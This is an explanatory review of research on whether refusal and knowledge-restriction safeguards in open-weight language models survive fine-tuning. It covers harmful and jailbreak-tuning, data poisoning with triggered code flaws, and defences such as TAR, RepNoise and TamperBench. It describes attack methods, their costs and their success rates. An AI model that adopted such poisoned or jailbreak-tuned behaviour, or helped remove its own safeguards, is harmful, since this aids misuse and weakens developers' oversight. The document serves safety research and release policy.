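# Whether safeguards in open-weight AI models can survive fine-tuning, and what follows for releasing them

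## How safeguards are built into a model, and why fine-tuning can remove them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families. Before releasing a language model, a developer usually trains it to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons and other serious harms. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a short round of this fine-tuning may remove the refusals. Researchers disagree about whether developers can prevent this. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, argues that such safeguards are illusory. Others are trying to make safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and the training method TAR, from 2024, was an early attempt. Meanwhile, developers and governments have to decide which models are fit to publish.

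### Open and closed weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, usually billions of numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The weights contain no separate list of forbidden subjects that a developer could lock. Any caution the model shows comes from the same numbers as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

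When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can screen questions and answers with a second program, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and quickly replace the model if someone finds a weakness. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls stop applying once the weights are open. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) stress in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that anyone considering a release should know they cannot take it back. The developer can publish a better version later, but existing copies of the old one will remain. An open-weight model's own safeguards therefore have to be in the weights, which the attacker controls.

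Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer uploads examples and the company does the training, so the company can at least inspect the examples and withdraw the resulting model.

### Refusing to answer and being unable to

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the example answer and calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to make that answer more likely. These directions of change are called the gradient. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process.

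Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Neither procedure deletes what the model learned earlier, so a model that refuses to explain how a toxin works may still retain everything it learned about toxins.

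Another kind of safeguard, knowledge restriction, is meant to make the model unable to supply dangerous material. The developer either trains the model to unlearn the material or leaves it out of pre-training. The main argument for this, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is that the knowledge is missing even if a user jailbreaks the model, meaning that they find a prompt that gets past its refusals. Li and colleagues had chiefly closed models in mind, and they concede that users can put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. But to do so, an attacker has to find the dangerous material and teach it to the model, whereas defeating refusal training only requires changing how the model responds. An attacker who has found the material already has a good part of what they wanted from the model. Much of this knowledge is also useful to defenders, especially in computer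 security, and the paper warns that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

It can be hard to tell which kind of safeguard a model has. Qi and colleagues propose checking by fine-tuning the model on data that contains nothing about the restricted subject. If the model's ability in that subject comes back, the information was probably never removed, and the "unlearning" was closer to a refusal.

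### The 2023 experiments

The most common method for fine-tuning a model with little compute is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* to give *Wx*, LoRA changes the result to *Wx + BAx* and trains only the two thin tables *B* and *A*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while an add-on with *B* 1,000 by 8 and *A* 8 by 1,000 holds 16,000. The add-on is a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

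Three papers from October 2023 established how little it took to undo refusal training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test instructions that received answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%. Well-meaning customers can also weaken safeguards by accident, because even harmless training data can have this effect. After training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

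In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and one hour on a graphics processor (GPU). Before fine-tuning, the models broke safety rules on between 0% and 25.5% of held-out test questions; afterwards, they did so on 98% or more. Their general ability barely changed. The developer of the two Llama models tested had used about 100,000 safety examples to train them, a thousand times as many as were needed to undo that training.

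Lermen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove safeguards even from a large model. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with LoRA on a single GPU for under $200, and the number of harmful requests it refused fell from 744 of 783 to 5.

These models are old and weak by present standards, and the papers contain little about how dangerous the answers were. They did establish that ordinary refusal training, as developers did it then, gave no real protection against someone who had the weights. FAR.AI's later work on jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when given a particular jailbreak prompt, builds on this finding.

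### Why so little training is enough

The best-known explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of their harmful test instructions with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. They then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and made its answers begin with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions. A model can therefore pass the usual safety tests after training that changes little more than the first few tokens of its answers.

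To see whether it does, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. This divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Their explanation is that human-written training examples almost never show someone starting on a harmful answer and then stopping, and that once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise.

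Fine-tuning then has very little to undo. When the same team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the early tokens produced the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them changed the most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The reason the training signal is concentrated at the start of a response is less settled. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that a refusal is easy to continue once it has begun, so the later tokens provide little training signal. They prove a version of this: if the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that point is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant limiting how strongly the weights can move the model's raw outputs. The bound therefore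 shrinks as the model becomes more confident. However, the probabilities they measured in real refusals are nearer one half than one, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is *C*, which places no useful limit on the gradient. The measurements do support the direction of the effect, since the base model's confidence climbs sharply after the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead argues that early tokens collect training signal from many places because they influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes only its own. Both explanations could be true. The pattern itself is no longer controversial, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known property of current models.

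*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a separate explanation, which is that pre-training data vastly outweighs safety data. The paper models training as data compression and derives that, when a model is trained further on a small new dataset, its fit to the smaller of two earlier datasets worsens faster, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. It compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. The derivation rests on heavy simplifications, such as a vocabulary of two tokens, so the exact ratio should not be taken literally. The experiments are more worrying, because models with more alignment training went back to their earlier behaviour faster when the training was reversed, and the effect grew with model size. If that holds generally, more refusal training alone will not help.

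A partial remedy follows from the few-tokens account. Qi and colleagues found that safety lasted longer when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the first tokens. This mostly helps closed models, because a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can impose the limit, whereas someone training a downloaded copy would have to choose to apply it.

### What it would mean for a safeguard to survive

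No safeguard can stop an attacker with unlimited money, who could ignore the published model and train a new one. But fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than that, so a safeguard is better judged by how close it brings the cost of misuse to the cost of training a new model. In their paper on durability, Qi and colleagues accordingly call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder.

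A claim that a safeguard is "harder" to remove needs a number, and one proposal borrows its measure from safe ratings. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A claim about a model's safeguard should likewise specify which methods of changing the weights it withstood, with how much data and computing, and over how many attempts. It should also state whether the concern is a determined attacker or an ordinary user who removes the safeguard by accident, because a method might prevent accidental removal but fail against an attacker.

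The comparison with a safe makes model safeguards look stronger than they are in one respect. A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt a person training a private copy of a model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender commits to a safeguard before release, and the attacker can then examine it before deciding how long to train. One success may also be enough for everybody, since the attacker can share the altered model or a small LoRA file. Safeguards should therefore be judged against the training budget of the most capable person willing to share, which may be far larger than the typical misuser's.

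The attacker also needs a usable model. Zloczower and colleagues define a successful attack as one that yields a model which complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. An attack fails if the resulting model agrees to everything but answers in gibberish. A defender can therefore succeed either by blocking the harmful behaviour or by making its return destroy the model's general ability, so every test needs to measure at least harmful compliance and general ability.

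### What the tests measure

Counting refusals is the obvious way to measure harmfulness, and a poor one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people rate 1,361 answers to forbidden questions for how far they actually gave the harmful help requested. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. Many answers contained no refusal and no useful information either. Their own automated grader, in which a language model marks each answer against a rubric, was off by about 0.01 on average. It computes

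score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two are marks out of five rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that is fully convincing but only middling in detail scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The score thus covers both willingness and ability.

A high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score on their set shows that the safeguard is gone, but not whether the model offers anything beyond what a search engine does. Researchers also use the grader with other sets of questions, and scores from different sets can't be compared.

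WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, tests whether a model has dangerous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about material that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the truly dangerous knowledge, to avoid publishing instructions for causing harm. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score is more reassuring, but Qi and colleagues caution that a model may lose the ability to choose the right option and still be able to explain the answer in its own words.

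MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary to professional level, is the usual test of general ability. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 62% before the attack and 63% after it. The result was alarming because the attack caused no measurable loss of ability. Studies of unlearning, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), pair MMLU with WMDP to check that a method has removed hazardous knowledge without also removing the model's other knowledge of biology.

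As a control, Zloczower and colleagues also run the same attack on a copy of the model without the safeguard. Without this control, a low harmfulness score after fine-tuning could simply mean that the attack was weak.

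## FAR.AI's case that refusal safeguards are illusory

FAR.AI argues that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals without reducing its abilities. A developer who releases such a model therefore also releases what FAR.AI calls its "evil twin", an equally capable copy without safeguards. FAR.AI applies this argument to both open-weight models and closed models that customers can fine-tune, and much of its evidence comes from closed models. The evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals is now very strong. It is harder to test whether the copy is equally capable, as FAR.AI's researchers admit.

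### Poisoned training data and larger models

The work began with data poisoning, in which a few harmful examples sit in an otherwise harmless training set. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three poisoned datasets. One dataset trained models to comply with harmful requests, another to show a political slant, and the third to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a particular year. The researchers measured how much each model's score changed during fine-tuning, so that they didn't count bad behavior the model already had as an effect of the training.

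Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. In a regression controlling for model family and the amount of poison, the score for harmful answers rose by 0.063 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001). If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on the 0 to 1 scale. The effect was smaller for political slant and not statistically significant for the code flaw (p = 0.129).

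Google's Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger models harder to corrupt. The team put the probability that this reversal was real at about 96% for harmful answers, but it may only mean that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually easy to corrupt and the larger ones are ordinary. It is also unclear why larger models are generally easier to corrupt. They tend to learn more from each example, so they may pick up bad habits quickly, as they would anything else. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, which would fit Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models revert faster, but Bowen's team did not test the two explanations against each other.

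The same project produced the first jailbreak-tuning result. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Jailbreak-tuning also adds a jailbreak prompt to the requests, and the attacker includes the same prompt when using the finished model. OpenAI's moderation system had disabled the versions of GPT-4o that the team trained on ordinary harmful data, but it did not block a jailbreak-tuned version. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful test requests that included the jailbreak before this training and 4% afterwards. Bowen and colleagues report that one author thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out that afternoon.

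### Four developers, one result

In February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used jailbreak-tuning on four models in *Illusory Safety*. Three were closed: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each the strongest model its maker then let customers fine-tune. The fourth, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was open-weight. Before fine-tuning, all four refused almost every request, and the highest StrongREJECT score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and seldom refused.

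R1-Distill-Llama-70B is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The team had tried jailbreak prompts on the full R1 but had not yet fine-tuned it, so the claim that fine-tuning removes R1's own guardrails was an extrapolation. It was probably correct, since the 2024 results give little reason to expect a larger model to resist better.

One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% on StrongREJECT and refused only 1.7% of requests, which made it the most harmful of all by these measures. But when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers had become much worse. They rightly set it aside and reported a lower-scoring version whose answers they had checked by hand. A high StrongREJECT score therefore can't establish by itself that a model has kept its abilities.

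The team sharply criticises the closed models' defences, arguing that a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped the attacks it used. More sophisticated attacks might get past such a filter, and the researchers know of no method that guarantees safety for a model that customers can fine-tune. Still, the point about filters counts against treating open and closed models as equally exposed, since only the owner of a closed model can impose one.

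### Why training on a jailbreak works

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), published that July, compared ten combinations of training and prompting. Its main results cover seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with further experiments on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The most effective jailbreaks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. Fine-tuning on these brought every closed model close to the maximum score. But with a set of strong published jailbreak prompts and no fine-tuning, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5.

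The attack also required little money, time or data. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average, and one on an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on modern hardware. In the open-weight experiments, as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusals almost entirely. Newer models were not always more resistant than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

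In *Illusory Safety*, FAR.AI hypothesized that a jailbreak marks a weak point in the model's safety training, and that jailbreak-tuning targets this point repeatedly, whereas ordinary harmful training spreads its effect. Two findings in the full paper support this. Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in tuning, although there were few data points. And when the researchers trained a model on ordinary harmful data and added the jailbreak only afterwards, they got just part of the effect, so the full effect apparently requires training on the two together.

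Other results fit less well. Ordinary harmful training gave GPT-4o a score of about 0.35, and adding a harmless instruction about writing style to the examples raised it to 0.7 or more. A style instruction is not a jailbreak, and it is hard to see what weak point it would mark. Random trigger words often raised the score too, though inconsistently on Llama and Qwen. Murphy and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for why these methods work, and no solution.

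### TamperBench

FAR.AI's results may partly reflect its choice of models and attacks, and most of the models were closed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test on open-weight models, and a more systematic one because it applies the same attacks and scoring to every model. It is not an independent check, since the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI led the project together and two of the researchers behind jailbreak-tuning took part.

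The benchmark covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Three of its nine attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning. Another three are ordinary harmful fine-tuning, one updating all the weights, one using LoRA, and one in a language other than English. Two use harmless training text, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last interferes with the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, an automated search tried 40 combinations of training settings. The researchers discarded every attempt that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

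That limit on lost capability proved necessary because the search could otherwise favour badly damaged models. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the highest-scoring version of Qwen3-8B had lost about 41 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. But the limit is coarse, because the team used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 40% of them correctly, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

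Every model's worst case was above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but only narrowly. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for harmful fine-tuning with LoRA.

By contrast, jailbreak-tuning had a large advantage on GPT-4o. Experiments by Murphy and colleagues on Llama and Qwen suggest an explanation for the difference. Every attack was weak with very little harmful training and reached the maximum with plenty, and jailbreak-tuning pulled ahead only in between. A company's moderation system keeps an attacker in that middle range by limiting how much harmful data gets through, but nobody limits what a person does with a downloaded model. For open weights, jailbreak-tuning is a modest improvement on attacks that already worked in 2023, and FAR.AI's case would be nearly as strong without it.

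A lower score on the benchmark can also mean that a model is less capable rather than safer. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Among Llama models, the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored higher after tampering than the base versions, apparently because they were better at answering questions of any sort. The Qwen3 family showed the opposite pattern, so the benchmark supports no general rule about whether base or instruction-trained models are safer to start from.

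### How the defended models did

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. After malicious attacks, four of the five refused about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused around 10% of the time. The exception was TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks and refused 38% of the time. On a second automated grader, TAR averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model and 0.70 for CRL, a method meant to scramble the model's internal representations of harmful requests.

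So TAR has some effect, but it fails as a safeguard against a determined attacker because its worst case, like that of every other defence, was above 0.74, and an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. TAR also made the model less capable before any attack. The TAR model answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while the other released defences kept at least 40%. Part of this was a formatting problem, since 22% of its responses failed to give the letter of an answer as asked. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the answers more leniently, the figure rose to 24%, still a heavy loss.

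The team also wrote its own versions of seven defences, including TAR and CRL, with mixed results. In a test against a single LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.18 to 0.03. RSN-Tune, a method meant to prevent accidental damage, showed no benefit, even when the team ran its inventors' code. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%. For CTRL at least, the training data or settings seem to be at fault, because ordinary training on the same data did similar damage. These figures are weak evidence of how well the methods would work if their inventors applied them, but a developer who wanted to adopt one would face the same difficulties.

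The main gap in this evidence is its limited coverage of large models. The full comparison stops at 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark's results for 32- and 70-billion-parameter models are preliminary. Many of the models that people worry about are far larger. FAR.AI's other experiments include some larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

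### Is the evil twin as capable as the original?

StrongREJECT rewards answers for being specific and convincing, but such answers can still be wrong. Murphy and colleagues concede that it "is not a true harmful task capabilities benchmark". They add that jailbreak-tuned models now score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them, so it remains unclear how much harm each model could help someone do.

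*Illusory Safety* gives a good example of the problem. An automated jailbreaking method tried to get a model to help with deceiving a doctor to obtain drugs. It turned the request into a vague question about a fictional character's worries. The model answered, and the grader gave the answer a high score, although it would have been of little use to anyone seeking drugs.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss directly. Judging a bomb design takes expertise, and publishing the correct one would be reckless. So they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then got past the refusals and counted the correct answers. They define the tax as

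tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" refers to the original model, without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. If the original gets 90% right and the jailbroken model 45%, the tax is 50%. Attacks that were about equally good at defeating refusals differed enormously on this measure. One that reworded the request lost up to 92% of the model's accuracy in mathematics, while another that filled the prompt with examples of compliance lost very little.

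Compliance alone therefore does not show how capable a model is. This weakens FAR.AI's case less than it might seem, because the largest losses in capability came from prompts that distorted the question, and a fine-tuned model can answer the question as asked. Some attacks also preserve nearly all of a model's capability, and an attacker needs only one such attack.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) is FAR.AI's most direct attempt to test what models can do once their safeguards are removed. It covers Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from under 5%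 for most models to as much as 95%.

The researchers multiply these two figures to get a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and call the increase after the safeguards are removed the safety gap. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.03 if it complies 4% of the time and 0.81 if it complies 95% of the time. The gap grew with model size, which Dombrowski and colleagues present as a central finding, but this growth nearly follows from the definition. When compliance starts near zero and ends near 100% for every model, the gap is roughly the model's accuracy, and larger models answer biology questions more accurately. The product also overstates the capabilities of weak models, since a fully compliant model that guessed at random would get 25% of the questions right and score 0.25. The researchers themselves call the measure only a proxy, because it combines compliance on dangerous questions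 with accuracy on harmless ones, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones.

Their results also include some evidence against "equally capable". On harmless trivia questions, a grader typically rated fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. But the loss was smaller in larger models, and refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly without training, caused almost none. Among closed models, MMLU scores held up after jailbreak-tuning in three of the four OpenAI models tested but fell in GPT-4.1 mini.

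General tests may also miss the abilities that matter. Hossain and colleagues tampered with six models and checked whether their scores on different tests changed together. Scores on most tests of reasoning and instruction-following fell when MMLU-Pro scores fell. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills, did not move with MMLU-Pro at all. A tampered model that passes the 10% limit could therefore have become worse at laboratory biology or stayed the same, and the benchmark's headline figures would not show which.

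"Equally capable" thus somewhat overstates the results of fine-tuning so far. It is still about right as an assumption for someone deciding how dangerous a release might be, because the measured losses in capability vary with the method and tend to be smaller in larger models, and an attacker can keep trying until a version works well.

None of these experiments measures how much harm such a model would do. *Illusory Safety* calls the evidence mixed, because models had already contributed to terrorism, influence operations and other harms, but people had many ways of doing the same things without AI. That assessment dates from February 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The same refusal scores on a stronger model would imply a greater risk of harm.

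It also depends on the harm. The University of Waterloo's press release about TamperBench, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, lists worries including mass disinformation, sophisticated email scams and instructions for making hazardous chemicals. In it, Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the study, says that a model without safeguards can work at a scale no single person could manage by hand. This is persuasive for scams and propaganda, even with small models, because they already write well enough and refusal was the main obstacle. Helping someone make a biological weapon requires correct, detailed and practical knowledge, and a score of 0.84 on questions a person could answer with a search engine is very weak evidence that a model has it.

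The argument also depends on the original model having the dangerous ability. FAR.AI limits its claim about the twin to purposes within the model's capabilities. The argument may therefore not apply to models whose developers kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data. TamperBench excludes such models and tests only safeguards that work by refusal, so its finding that every model broke doesn't show whether data filtering would hold.

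## The case that safeguards can be made to last

Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards last. Some train a finished model to resist later fine-tuning, and others filter dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering has held up much better so far, but researchers have undone it too, in one experiment for about $80.

### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attackers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues used it on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to restrict the model's knowledge.

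The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to withstand fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues pushed the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random values, so that it produced nonsense on those subjects. The resistance training then repeats four steps, 750 times in their main experiments:

1. Copy the model and briefly fine-tune the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
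2. Measure how safe the attacked copy still is, and calculate which changes to its weights would make it safer.
3. Calculate which changes would preserve the original model's performance on harmless text.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the original model.

An exact version of step 2 would trace how a change to the original weights carries through the whole simulated attack. That may not be feasible for a large model, so TAR calculates the changes for the attacked copy and applies them directly to the original.

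Taken together, the steps look for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[*R*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *K*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. *R* is low if the attacked model is still safe. *K* is low if the unattacked model predicts harmless text well and represents it internally much as it did before. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and general ability.

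An earlier method chose *R* to make the attacker's loss (the error in predicting hazardous text) as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss shoot up in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then quickly brought it back down. The loss also has no upper limit, so pushing it up can make training unstable.

TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are:

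*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of every possible next token. With only four possible tokens, a model that gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.17 (using natural logarithms). If it gives each of them 25%, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible. With this target, the model eventually learned to frustrate the simulated attacker from the first step to the last.

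### TAR's results, and what happened when others repeated the attacks

The undefended Llama model answered 70.5% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. The best of the other methods tested averaged 61.3%. In chemistry and computer security, TAR's averages after attack were within four points of guessing. But the biosecurity version also lost general knowledge, with accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions falling from 67.3% to 54.7%.

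TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge, so the case for it depends on knowledge restriction. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The TAR model's rating for conversation also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Even there, an average over 26 attacks doesn't show how well the most successful ones worked. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection against methods such as LoRA varied, and one of their own LoRA attacks largely broke the safeguard.

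Qi and colleagues retested TAR in December 2024, together with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful requests towards noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 examples. But their code always presented those examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings they tried, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

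For TAR, they reran three attacks from the original study, five times each with new random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on the biosecurity questions. In the retest, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

The undefended model scored 70.5%, which is 45.5 points above guessing (25%). In TAR's own tests, attackers regained an average of 10.2 of those points (35.2 − 25), or about 22% of the lost ability. In the retest, they regained at least 35 points (60 − 25), or 77%. The comparison is a little unfair to TAR because the first figure is an average and the second comes from the best runs, but attackers can also rerun an attack and keep the best result.

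Some of TAR's apparent strength came from making fine-tuning unstable. In the first few steps, the gradients became so large that the weight updates could ruin the attacker's model. Ordinary adjustments to stabilise the training removed most of this protection. Qi and colleagues also restored much of the WMDP score by training on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, which suggests that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model.

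The side effects were worse than the MMLU scores suggested, and a developer could hardly release the TAR model as a useful product. It solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often wrote nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as what microbiology is. On one set of harmful requests unrelated to the restricted knowledge, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

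These figures are for a corrected version of the model. In October 2024, before the retest came out, Tamirisa and colleagues announced that they had found contamination in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, and released a replacement. The contamination was biology material. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama's usual chat format, the first version could still answer over 45% of them. The replacement did not, but its answers to harmless biology questions were considerably more garbled.

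Tamirisa and colleagues also now claim less for TAR. According to Qi and colleagues, the original claim was that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps, which is easier to reconcile with the retest.

### Training for longer

TAR and RepNoise could just be two weak examples. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, including these two, by how they try to defeat the attacker. Twelve mainly use "anchoring", which blocks the harmful behaviour, and three use "self-destruction", which ruins the model's general ability if that behaviour returns.

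CTRAP, a self-destruction method, simulates one step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD, another such method, trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests. An attacker who tries to reverse this behavior is expected to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The team tested four anchoring methods and two self-destruction methods on four models. They attacked each defended model at three strengths, giving 72 runs, and kept training to see whether the protection wore off. In all 72, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1, at the highest strength, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score of 0.528.

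Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but that count makes the result look more decisive than it is, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. Most of the rises were large, though, and self-destruction often did too little damage to stop an attacker. When the team attacked CTRAP on a model called Zephyr, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 57% to 50%.

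The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA, an anchoring method that puts extra emphasis on the safety examples a model forgets most easily, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 in every run. But it also lowered the model's accuracy before any attack to 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and the strongest attack reduced it further to 37.8%. StrongREJECT scores also depend on ability, so some of VAA's success may reflect a less capable model. With VAA, Qwen3's harmfulness rose to 0.363 at one point, and the model also lost much of its general ability.

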